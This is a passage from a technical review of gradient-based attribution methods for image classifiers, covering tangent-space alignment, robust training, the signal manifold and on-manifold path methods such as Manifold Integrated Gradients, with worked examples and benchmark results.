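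On MNIST32, the average fraction was 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient. Squaring the fraction gives the share of the squared length that is tangent to the manifold, which is about 10 per cent for the gradient and 1 per cent for a random vector. Ordinary training therefore produces gradients that follow the manifold to some extent, but about 90 per cent of their squared length is still normal to it.

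Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also had a higher fraction in the tangent space than the plain gradient. On CIFAR-10, Input × Gradient again had the highest fraction. Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole MNIST32 procedure ten times, starting with a new autoencoder each time. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs, and in the tenth none improved on the plain gradient.

The advantage of Input × Gradient may come partly from the black background. Multiplying by the pixel values sets the attribution to zero wherever the image is black, and the tangent directions are also close to zero in corners where no digit appears. If the tangent directions involve only 256 of the 1,024 pixels, a random vector confined to those pixels has a fraction of about √(10/256), or 0.2, in the tangent space. This is twice the chance level, even though the vector contains no information from a classifier.

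The remove-and-retrain benchmark (ROAR), which the researchers used as a check, has a similar weakness. It deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new classifier on what remains, and records how far the accuracy falls. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient did best among the explanation methods, but a ranking based on the tangent space alone did better. That ranking scores each pixel by the tangent fraction of the vector that brightens only that pixel, so it doesn't use a classifier. Because ROAR trains a new classifier, it tests whether the pixels contain information about the label, which the original network may not have used. Bordt and colleagues point out that the tangent ranking would fail on images with a second, irrelevant object.

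### What people preferred

To find out whether tangent attributions look better to people, the researchers had 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, compare pairs of attribution maps. In the CIFAR-10 task, the students chose which map better highlighted the object in the image. In the two MNIST tasks, they chose which map was more structured. In every task they could also answer that the maps were similar.

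| Task | Tangent fractions | Decisions | Chose the more tangent map | Chose the less tangent map | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highlights the object | 0.43 and 0.27 | 300 | 217 | 36 | 47 |
| MNIST, tangent part or normal part | 1 and 0 | 600 | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| MNIST, two attributions | 0.38 and 0.32 | 600 | 315 | 143 | 142 |

The preference is clear in all three tasks, even in the last one, where the difference was only 0.06. However, the 300 decisions about CIFAR-10 came from 30 people looking at 15 cases, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent observations. The near-unanimous result for MNIST is also less surprising than it seems, because the tangent directions of a digit are changes to its strokes, while the normal part is spread over 1,014 other directions and looks much like static.

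None of the questions concerned the classifier, so the study measured only how the maps look, and a map can look right without being faithful. The CIFAR-10 question puts a faithful map at a disadvantage if the classifier relies on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on images of clothing with a coloured square in the corner. For those networks, a map that correctly highlighted the square would have ranked below one that highlighted the shirt.

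Bordt and colleagues reworded their claim in a way that fits this evidence. The first version of their paper called alignment with the tangent space a necessary criterion for meaningful explanations. The revised abstract calls it a criterion for explanations that are perceptually aligned, meaning they match what people see in the image.

### Tangent gradients and what the classifier has learned

The tangent fraction changes during training largely independently of accuracy. Before training, the gradients on MNIST32 were no more tangent than random vectors. They became much more tangent in the first steps, then less so as the network fitted the labels more closely. Gradients also aligned with the manifold when the training labels were random, so the network could not have learned to tell the digits apart. This makes sense because, at least in a linear classifier, gradient descent builds the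 weights from training images regardless of their labels.

A high fraction is therefore no evidence that a map describes what the classifier has learned. Random tangent vectors have a fraction of 1, but they fail a standard sanity check that tests whether maps change when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones.

A low fraction does not prove that an explanation is bad either. Bordt and colleagues showed this, perhaps unintentionally, with an accurate classifier whose gradients are normal to the manifold at about half of the data. The manifold is a closed curve that mostly follows the edges of a cube in the ambient space. Half of the curve runs along the first coordinate, and the rest runs at right angles to it. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the maximum-margin network responds only to that coordinate, so its gradient points the same way everywhere and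 is tangent to half of the curve and normal to the other half.

The paper presents this as a failure of ordinary training. But the label and the network both depend only on the first coordinate, and the gradient correctly identifies it at every point. Tangent projection would replace this explanation with zeros on half of the curve, where small steps along the manifold do not change the score. This is a strong reason to doubt that a faithful explanation has to be tangent to the manifold.

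### Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's outputs

Using an autoencoder's outputs as data makes the measurement exact, but it also changes the classifier. Decoder outputs have no sensor noise, so training constrains the part of the gradient normal to the manifold as little as possible. They also lack fine detail that a classifier trained on the original photographs can use. Because the decoder cannot produce this detail, any sensitivity to it counts as normal to the manifold.

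Results from ordinary face classifiers suggest that the difference matters. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* applied the same measure to two networks trained on real photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, using Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to estimate the tangent space. Their gradients had tangent fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18. The autoencoder has 256 latent numbers for 12,288 pixel values, which puts the chance level at about 0.14. The tangent fraction on MNIST32 was three times the chance level, while those of the face classifiers were barely above it. The fractions could be this low because the gradients do not follow the manifold or because the autoencoder misses part of it, and the measurement cannot distinguish between the two.

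### Robust training

Training a classifier to resist small changes in the image raises the fraction a great deal. An adversarial example is an image with a change that a person would hardly notice, chosen to make the classifier fail. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst such change to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

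Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the label, ℓ for the training loss and ε for the largest change allowed. The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent, which takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step takes the image more than ε from the original, the method moves it back within that distance.

On MNIST32, adversarial training raised the average tangent fraction of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues found an improvement on all the datasets they tested, and the fraction no longer declined late in training. At 0.68, 46 per cent of the gradient's squared length is tangent. Averaged over directions, the squared slope is about 87 times as large in a tangent direction as in a normal one, compared with 11 times for the ordinary network. Just over half of the robust gradient's squared length is still normal, because normal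 directions outnumber tangent ones by about a hundred to one.

Unlike tangent projection, which changes only the explanation, robust training changes the classifier itself. The plain gradient still correctly describes the classifier's local behaviour.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, set out to explain why robust training has this effect. They start by comparing how much a score changes under noise in normal directions and under noise in all directions:

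$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{normal}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

In this formula, u is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and $u_{\text{normal}}$ is the part of u normal to the manifold. A low ρ means that the classifier is off-manifold robust, so most of its response to noise comes from the tangent part.

For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x) · u, and the expected square of this is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². With only the normal part of the noise, it is σ²‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖². The factor σ² cancels, which leaves

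$$\rho = \frac{\lVert (I-P)\nabla f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2} = 1 - T^2$$

where T is the tangent fraction of the gradient. On MNIST32, the fractions 0.31 and 0.68 correspond to ρ of about 0.90 and 0.54. Off-manifold robustness and tangent gradients are therefore the same property when the noise is small. The theorem does not explain why robust networks have this property, but it reduces the puzzle to a simpler question, which is why robust training makes a network less sensitive to normal changes than to tangent ones.

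The equivalence can fail for larger noise because the manifold may bend back on itself. On the unit circle, a step of length 2 from (1, 0) towards the centre is normal to the circle where it starts, but it ends at (−1, 0), which is also on the circle.

### The signal manifold

Photographs of cats and dogs also vary in their backgrounds. Slightly darkening a lawn is a change tangent to the data manifold, but a good classifier should ignore it if the lawn is unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue that the gradients people find meaningful follow a narrower set, which they call the signal manifold.

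To define it, they split each image into two groups of pixels. The distractor is a part whose distribution is the same for every class, and the signal is what remains, with as few pixels as possible. The signal manifold is the set of signal parts of all the images. They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. Its gradient follows from Bayes' rule, assuming equally common classes:

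$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \sum_{j} p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each term on the right contains the score for one class, the direction in which images of that class become more likely fastest. The distractor contributes equally to every class, and the probabilities add up to 1, so its contribution cancels. (The densities are not defined for images exactly on a thin manifold, so the argument uses a slightly noisy version of the data.)

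For example, suppose an image has an object pixel s and a background pixel b. In class A, s is normally distributed around 1, and in class B around −1, while b is normally distributed around 0 in both. All the standard deviations are 1. At s = 0, the scores are (1, −b) for class A and (−1, −b) for class B, and each class has a probability of one half. The gradient of log p(A | x) is then (1, −b) − (0, −b) = (1, 0), which has no background component.

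The proof works only if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class, which the definition does not require. Suppose one pixel shows an object lit by a lamp of varying brightness, and another shows a white wall lit by the same lamp. The wall's brightness has the same distribution for every class, so the wall is a distractor by definition. But the best classifier compares the object with the wall to correct for the lighting, so its gradient has a large entry at the wall. A map that showed only the object would omit a pixel that the classifier uses.

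Srinivas and colleagues mention other cases in which the split does not help. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor, because the whole digit bears on the label. In a dataset with many varied classes, almost any background gives some information about the class. The signal is then the whole image, and even a perfect classifier's gradient need not highlight any particular part of it.

### Why a uniform penalty acts mostly on normal directions

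Robust training does not distinguish between tangent and normal directions, so it may seem odd that it affects them differently. The explanation that Srinivas and colleagues propose is easiest to see for a method that adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \lVert P\nabla f(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert (I-P)\nabla f(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

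A classifier can tell a 3 from an 8 only if its score changes along the manifold, so reducing the tangent part of the gradient eventually lowers accuracy. Reducing the normal part does not lower accuracy if the data lie exactly on the manifold. A moderate penalty on the gradient therefore removes mostly the normal part.

In a linear classifier, this effect is exact. All weights (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 1 give the bank's applicants the same scores. A small penalty on the squared length of the gradient selects the shortest of them, about (0.86, 0.34). Tangent projection gives the same weights, but with the penalty, the bank's classifier uses them to compute its scores. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues have no proof and rely on experiments. They also note that the argument is not exact when the data manifold and the signal manifold differ.

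### Three regimes of robustness

In the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used three kinds of robust training (a gradient penalty, training on noisy copies, and adversarial training) at many strengths, with ten random starts each. An autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions supplied the tangent spaces. They then added tangent or normal noise of the same size to each image and measured how much the network's output changed.

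The results fell into three regimes, in the same order for all three methods:

- **Weak robustness.** Networks with little or no robust training were accurate, but normal noise changed their output more than tangent noise did.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With stronger training, the response to normal noise fell below the response to tangent noise, which had hardly changed. These networks were still accurate.
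- **Excessive robustness.** With even stronger training, the response to tangent noise fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

The drop in accuracy supports the argument about the split penalty, because it began when the networks lost their sensitivity to tangent changes. The result for weak robustness is harder to reconcile with the findings of Bordt and colleagues. If ordinary gradients are more tangent to the manifold than random vectors are, tangent noise should have a larger effect than noise of the same size normal to the manifold, at least when the noise is small. Classifiers trained only on reconstructions may behave differently from classifiers trained on the original photographs.

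Srinivas and colleagues also measured how natural the gradients look. They compared the network's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, an image-like pattern, using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from the internal activations of another image network. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked in the middle regime and then fell. On ImageNet, it also rose with robustness across a set of existing robust networks. When they trained excessively robust networks on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, both accuracy and similarity declined.

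Using the score as the reference limits what this comparison can show. The score covers everything that makes an image realistic, including the background, but according to the theory, the distractor should vanish from the gradient. A gradient that closely resembles the score may therefore follow the data manifold without following the signal manifold. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers also summed the gradients of all ten raw scores. Adding the same function to every raw score can change this sum arbitrarily without changing any prediction. This is less of a concern because they obtained similar results with single-class gradients and a diffusion model that takes the class into account. They acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which is not available.

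A smaller experiment tests the signal manifold directly. Each image contained an MNIST digit with the letter A above or below it, and the label depended only on the digit. The researchers added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence for the theory when the distractor is always the same letter, but backgrounds in photographs vary far more.

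*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds on the theory, citing off-manifold robustness as a reason to measure distances between images with adversarially trained networks.

### Explanations that do not need a manifold

Robust gradients may look better for other reasons. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why the maps of robust networks often highlight only a few pixels. Many adversarial attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. Training against such attacks acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which tends to set most entries to zero. They proved this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many neurons, much data and small attacks. Their proof assumes that data can occur everywhere in the region of inputs,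 so the result does not depend on a manifold.

In the bank example, the weights that robust training favours depend on the type of attack. Among weights with w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 1, the sum of absolute values is smallest at (1, 0), where it is 1, compared with about 1.21 at (0.86, 0.34). Training against attacks that are limited separately on each feature therefore favours (1, 0), which is sparse but not tangent, while training against attacks limited by the overall length of the change favours (0.86, 0.34), which is tangent but not sparse. Both kinds of training make the classifier robust, but the resulting explanations differ on whether tax matters. Bordt and colleagues, and Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, used attacks limited by overall length, so their results may not hold for attacks limited on each feature.

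Other experiments tested the reverse effect, by training for natural-looking gradients and then measuring robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the training loss that pushes gradients towards chosen directions. With directions derived from a diffusion model, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 55 per cent of images under attack and 79 per cent of unaltered images. The figures were 0 and 94 per cent for an ordinary network, and 61 and 87 per cent for one trained on adversarial examples.

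Training with much cruder gradient directions also improved robustness. In one version, the gradient for each class had to point from the current image towards a single, arbitrarily chosen training image of that class. The network still classified 47 per cent of images correctly under attack. These directions are not generally tangent to the manifold, because a straight line between two unrelated photographs passes through images that look like one photograph laid over the other. Gradients can therefore look more natural and make a network more robust without closely following the tangent space.

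Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a modern transformer network on ImageNet with a penalty on gradient size, applied only to unaltered images. It reached 52 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 56 per cent for adversarial training, which requires more computation. They also found that pushing gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image improved robustness considerably, without any explicit penalty on gradient size. Because edges are easy to compute from the image alone, a gradient map that traces an object's outline may reflect a simple training rule, and a viewer could easily mistake it for evidence that the network understands the object.

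*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes another example, classifiers with a built-in limit on steepness, whose output can never change by more than the distance the input moves. With a suitable training loss, their gradients are concentrated on relevant parts of the image and point towards the nearest real example of another class. The limit applies equally in all directions, so these networks fit the argument about the split penalty, but they fit an explanation based on smoothness alone equally well.

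### Costs and limits of robust gradients

Robust training usually reduces accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84 to 77 per cent. Training directly for tangent gradients has a similar effect. In the study of face classifiers, raising the tangent fraction from 0.18 to 0.41 reduced accuracy from 96.5 to 91.8 per cent. A hospital that wanted clearer maps would have to use a classifier that makes more mistakes, and the maps would explain that classifier, not the more accurate one it replaced.

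Gradients that follow the manifold can also weaken privacy, because they contain more recognisable information about the training data. Training faces were easier to reconstruct from face classifiers whose gradients were moderately more tangent to the manifold, although the effect reversed when alignment went so far that accuracy suffered. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that the gradients of more robust face classifiers generally showed clearer facial features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

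These measurements all concern gradients at or near realistic images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead started from random static and followed the gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, measured by how evenly their variance was spread, while real images of one class varied in about 10. An estimate based on nearest neighbours gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's images and about 20 for the real ones.

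Across 18 networks, greater robustness was associated with a lower dimension, as expected if robust training removes sensitivity to changes normal to the manifold. But even the most robust networks confidently classified a vast range of images as objects that no person would see in them. A network may therefore have gradients nearly tangent to the manifold at real photographs and still respond strongly to meaningless patterns further away. Methods such as Integrated Gradients also take gradients in that more distant region.

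## Attribution along paths that stay on the manifold

With a black baseline, the straight path of Integrated Gradients passes only through dimmed copies of the photograph. In a real photograph at 2 per cent brightness, sensor noise would hide most of the detail, but a copy dimmed to that level is clean. Few training images look like these dimmed copies, so training does little to constrain how the classifier responds to them.

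*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with the straight path. Because all pixels brighten in proportion, the main features of a dog, for example, appear almost at once. The classifier's score therefore rises steeply near the start and then hardly changes, and the gradients along this plateau add mostly noise to the attribution map. The paper replaces the straight line with the shortest path on a manifold learned by a variational autoencoder (VAE).

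### Shortest paths on a learned manifold

A small step δ in the latent space changes the decoder's output by about Jδ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The squared length of that change is $\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \delta$. The matrix

$$G(z) = J(z)^{\top} J(z)$$

is the pullback metric, so named because it carries distances in the ambient space back to the latent space. If γ(t) is a path in the latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, the decoded path has length

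$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^{\top}\, G(\gamma(t))\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt$$

A geodesic is the path that makes this length as small as possible for given endpoints.

For the circle decoder, (cos z, sin z), G is 1 everywhere. The path from z = 0 to z = π/2 decodes to a quarter of the circle, of length π/2 ≈ 1.57. The straight line between its endpoints is shorter, at 1.41, but its midpoint lies 0.29 inside the circle.

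A geodesic avoids unrealistic images only if the decoder cannot produce them, so a latent space with too many dimensions can undo its benefit. Suppose the decoder has a second latent dimension for the radius, so that it produces z₁(cos z₂, sin z₂). A straight line in the latent space from (1, 0) to (1, π/2) still decodes to the arc. But the decoder can now also produce points inside the circle, so the shortest path between the decoded endpoints is a straight line of length 1.41, and the geodesic method gives the same result as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

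For images, the path has to be found numerically:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph to get the codes at the two ends.
2. Place a series of codes $z_1, \ldots, z_{T-1}$ between them, for example along a straight line in the latent space.
3. Decode all the codes and compute the energy, $E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_k \lVert g(z_{k+1}) - g(z_k) \rVert^2$.
4. Adjust the intermediate codes to lower E.
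5. Decode the final codes and take the classifier's gradients at the resulting images.

Step 4 pulls each image towards the average of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder allows. In the limit of many codes, the squared length of a path is at most 2E, and equals 2E only if the images are evenly spaced. Minimising the energy therefore gives a short, evenly spaced path. An earlier method, EIG (2020), stops after step 2 and uses the straight line in the latent space.

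### What carries over from Integrated Gradients

Let x(t) be the decoded path. The attribution of pixel i is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x(t)\big)\, \frac{dx_i}{dt}\, dt$$

By the chain rule, the terms for all the pixels sum to the rate at which the score changes along the path, so the attributions add up to the total change in the score, whichever path connects the endpoints. A pixel that the classifier ignores gets zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, this formula is the only reasonable way to divide the change once the path is fixed, so only the path and its starting point remain to be chosen.

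The sum is only approximate because a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. On small photographs of birds, Zhang and colleagues measured an average error of 19 per cent of the score change with 10 steps, 5 per cent with 50 and 1.3 per cent with 200. The endpoints can also differ from the intended ones. If the autoencoder blurs the photograph, the attributions add up to the change in score between two reconstructions.

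Two other properties depend on the path being straight. The first is symmetry, which means that features with identical roles in the score and the same values at both ends of the path get equal attributions. For the score x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½, but a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives them 0 and 1. The second is that a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the image gets zero attribution. On a curved path, such a pixel can brighten and darken again, and end up with a non-zero attribution. This can be an advantage, because with a black baseline the straight path always gives zero attribution to a black object.

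### An example on the unit circle

Suppose the data lie on the unit circle and the classifier's score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$$

The bracket is zero on the circle, so the score there equals x₁, and c affects the score only away from the circle. With (1, 0) as the baseline and (0, 1) as the input, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the attributions must add up to −1.

The gradient is (1 + 2cx₁, 2cx₂). On the straight path, (1 − t, t), the attributions are

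$$A_1 = -\int_0^1 \big(1 + 2c(1-t)\big)\, dt = -(1 + c), \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 2ct\, dt = c$$

On the arc, (cos s, sin s), they are

$$A_1 = -\int_0^{\pi/2} (1 + 2c\cos s)\sin s\, ds = -(1 + c), \qquad A_2 = \int_0^{\pi/2} 2c \sin s \cos s\, ds = c$$

The arc stays on the manifold but gives exactly the same attributions as the straight line, and both sets depend on c. They match because this score is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Zhang and colleagues proved that every path between the same endpoints gives the same attributions for any such additive score, so the path matters only if features interact.

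To remove c, we also have to project the gradient onto the tangent direction, (−sin s, cos s), at each point of the arc. The gradient's component in that direction is −sin s, so the projected gradient is (sin² s, −sin s cos s), and

$$A_1 = -\int_0^{\pi/2} \sin^3 s\, ds = -\frac{2}{3}, \qquad A_2 = -\int_0^{\pi/2} \sin s \cos^2 s\, ds = -\frac{1}{3}$$

| Calculation | x₁ and x₂, any c | c = 0 | c = 3 |
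|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | −(1 + c) and c | −1 and 0 | −4 and 3 |
| Arc | −(1 + c) and c | −1 and 0 | −4 and 3 |
| Arc with projected gradient | −2/3 and −1/3 | −2/3 and −1/3 | −2/3 and −1/3 |

The normal part of the gradient is perpendicular to the path, so its contributions cancel when summed over all features. Individual attributions still depend on c because these contributions do not cancel within each feature.

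Projection breaks the rule that a feature the classifier ignores should get zero attribution. At c = 0, for example, the score is x₁, so the classifier ignores x₂ everywhere. The unprojected attributions, −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, are correct. The projected ones give x₂ a third of the credit, because x₂ has to rise as x₁ falls on the circle.

An on-manifold path does remove the influence of the classifier's behavior away from the manifold, but not the influence of its slope normal to the manifold at points on it. If the extra term is instead k(x₁² + x₂² − 1)², its value and gradient are both zero on the circle. The straight path then attributes −1 + 2k/3 to x₁ and −2k/3 to x₂. For k = 3, these are 1 and −2, so x₁ appears to raise the score. The arc gives −1 and 0 for every k.

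Projecting with a single tangent space does not solve the problem either. As a shortcut, Anders and colleagues used the original image's tangent space along the whole straight path. In the circle example, this gives attributions of −(1 + c) and 0, so the result still depends on c and no longer adds up to −1. *Attribution Through the Decoder* describes the same effect for networks that output a direction. In one example, an input changes only the length of the output vector, not the predicted direction. Projecting Integrated Gradients once, at the endpoint, gives this input an attribution of about −2.56, while using the derivative of the direction along the whole path gives it zero.

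### Geodesics from a variational autoencoder

Zaher and colleagues tested their method, Manifold Integrated Gradients, on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. They passed the photographs through a VAE and trained classifiers on the reconstructions. They then integrated the ordinary gradient along geodesics without projecting it, so the classifier's slope normal to the manifold can still affect their maps.

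Infidelity compares the change in score that an attribution map predicts for a random perturbation with the actual change. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. Lower is better for both. On the pet images, ordinary Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 7.65 and a sensitivity of 0.87. Averaging it over noisy copies of the image reduced these to 4.30 and 0.42, and keeping the path on the manifold reduced them to 1.86 and 0.17. The three methods ranked in the same order on the flower images.

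The paper also reports attacks on the explanations, which make small changes to the photograph so that its straight-path map imitates the map of another image. Across three classifiers on the pets, the straight-path maps before and after the attack had a structural similarity of 0.36 to 0.48 (1 means identical), compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for the geodesic maps. But these attacks targeted the straight path, and the paper acknowledges that an attack designed for the geodesic could work much better.

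The measurements also leave out EIG, the closest alternative, so they do not show that a geodesic is better than a straight line in the latent space. The paper compares the two only visually, and in one example the attribution maps are similar because the learned manifold is nearly flat there.

The VAE could not reproduce the plain black image used as the baseline, so Zaher and colleagues added plain black and plain white images to its training data. This puts the baseline on the learned manifold but does not supply any real images between black and a dog. The decoder has to generate those intermediate images without training data for them, and in the paper's example the area around the dog's nose appears first. Another decoder could produce the ears first, which would change the attributions if the classifier combines the two features.

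### Geodesics from the classifier

Other methods use "geodesic" in a sense unrelated to the data manifold. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) measure the length of a small step by how much it changes the classifier's score. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, looks for a path that avoids steep regions of the score, and the images along it need not be realistic. On photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, masking the pixels it ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than masking those chosen by the other methods tested.

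Under this metric, the length of a path is the total distance the score moves up and down, so all paths along which the score never falls are equally short. Because the metric does not select one path, Salek and Enguehard add a preference for staying near the straight line when they work with images. Their theorem that the absolute attributions along a geodesic add up to the size of the score change does not hold in general. For the score 2x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by 1.

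*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) compared both kinds of geodesic with the straight path on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six standard classifiers. The deletion test replaces pixels with blurred values, highest-ranked first, and records the average remaining confidence, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher average confidence is better.

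| Classifier | Deletion, straight | Deletion, VAE geodesic | Deletion, classifier geodesic | Insertion, straight | Insertion, VAE geodesic | Insertion, classifier geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.271 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.178 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.430 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.159 | 0.481 | 0.491 | 0.527 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.278 | 0.288 | 0.199 | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.607 |
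| ResNet-152 | 0.324 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.587 | 0.609 | 0.651 |
| VGG-19 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.490 |

The VAE geodesic was slightly worse than the straight path on deletion for every classifier, and better on insertion for three of the six. The classifier geodesic beat both on every measure in the table, although its infidelity was in the thousands, compared with less than 0.5 for the straight path. It ranked pixels well, but the sizes of its attributions were far off.

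The VAE geodesic reduced infidelity for all six classifiers (from 0.104 to 0.058 on ResNet-18, for example), but SmoothGrad, which uses no manifold, did at least as well on all six. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the map, since a map of zeros would score no worse than the average squared change in the output. Martino and Tschiatschek used a simplified version of the method that averages gradients of the probability, which are very small when the classifier is confident. Part of the improvement may come from these small gradients.

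Their version also used only 12 points per path and a pretrained VAE, and the classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs. The test therefore replicates the original experiments only loosely, but it is closer to how someone would use the method on an existing classifier. In this test, the method showed no clear advantage in finding the important pixels.

### Paths from a generative flow

Zhang and colleagues used a generative flow to choose both the path and the baseline. The flow turns random noise into images by moving each point along a learned velocity field. Running it backwards from a photograph produces a particular noise image, which is the baseline. The path is the flow's route from that noise image back to the photograph.

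The paper calls the ideal path a transport geodesic. This path belongs to the flow with the smallest average squared speed among all flows that turn the noise distribution into the image distribution. In this flow, each point travels in a straight line, so the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a separate noise baseline for each photograph. The "geodesic" is a shortest path between two distributions, not a path on the data manifold. The images along each line are generally mixtures of noise and photograph, and the paper does not claim that they are realistic.

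On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 classifier, the learned paths were only 2.3 per cent longer than straight lines. One test blacks out the highest-ranked pixels and measures the remaining raw score, so lower is better. The flow scored 0.456, a path from a diffusion model 0.444, and ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.670, but results varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.95. On photographs of faces, the three methods scored almost the same, at 0.184, 0.175 and 0.188.

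A further experiment on a subset of CIFAR-10 separated the effect of the path from that of the baseline:

| Baseline and path | Deletion, black (lower is better) | Deletion, blur (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual baseline, straight path | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Noise from the flow, learned path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Noise from the flow, straight path | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

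With the same noise baseline, the straight path did about as well as the learned one, so nearly all the improvement over ordinary Integrated Gradients came from the baseline. The flow sets the baseline automatically, but the baseline still depends on the noise distribution and the training run. Attribution maps from three separately trained flows had an average structural similarity of 0.72. Retraining each flow on its own pairs of noise and generated images, which straightens the paths, raised this to 0.91.

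### Paths through observed data

A path can also go through real data points, without a generative model. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, used such paths to explain a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network converts these counts to vectors. Half a copy doesn't exist, so a straight path between two people's genotypes passes through inputs the network wasn't built to receive.

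Their method connects each person in the training data to the five with the most similar genotypes. It then finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient and integrates the gradient along it. Everyone in between must match the healthy person and the patient wherever those two agree, so that variants they share receive no attribution. This condition is strict, since the two agree on about 1,040 variants on average. If there is no suitable chain, the method integrates along the straight line between them instead.

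The data came from 217 people, 157 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Gradients were on average 2.5 times as large along the straight path as along the chain, and varied about ten times as much from step to step. The two paths' rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41.

Niwarthana and colleagues ran two deletion tests, in which lower scores are better. The first resets the top-ranked variants one by one, which favours methods that treat variants independently. The chain scored 0.39 and the straight path 0.48. The second replaces the altered genotype with the nearest real one, which favours the chain. The chain scored 0.35 and the straight path 0.47. The strongest competitor, which fills in removed variants from other people's genotypes, scored 0.39 and 0.36. The chain is therefore better than the straight path but hardly better than this competitor, and the test group contained only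 about 22 people.

A simulation with 30 planted variants supports the conclusion from the circle example. When the variants' effects added up, the chain and the straight path found the variants about equally well (scores of 0.62 and 0.61 with 2,000 simulated people, where 1 is perfect). When the effects interacted, the chain scored 0.57 and the straight path 0.31. With 200 people, close to the size of the real study, the scores fell to 0.19 and 0.11, too low to identify individual variants reliably.

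The points between two neighbours on the chain are still unobserved. For genotypes, the neighbours were about a third as far from the patient as the baseline was. Photographs in an ordinary collection are much further apart, so the method is unlikely to transfer directly to them.

### What the baseline still decides

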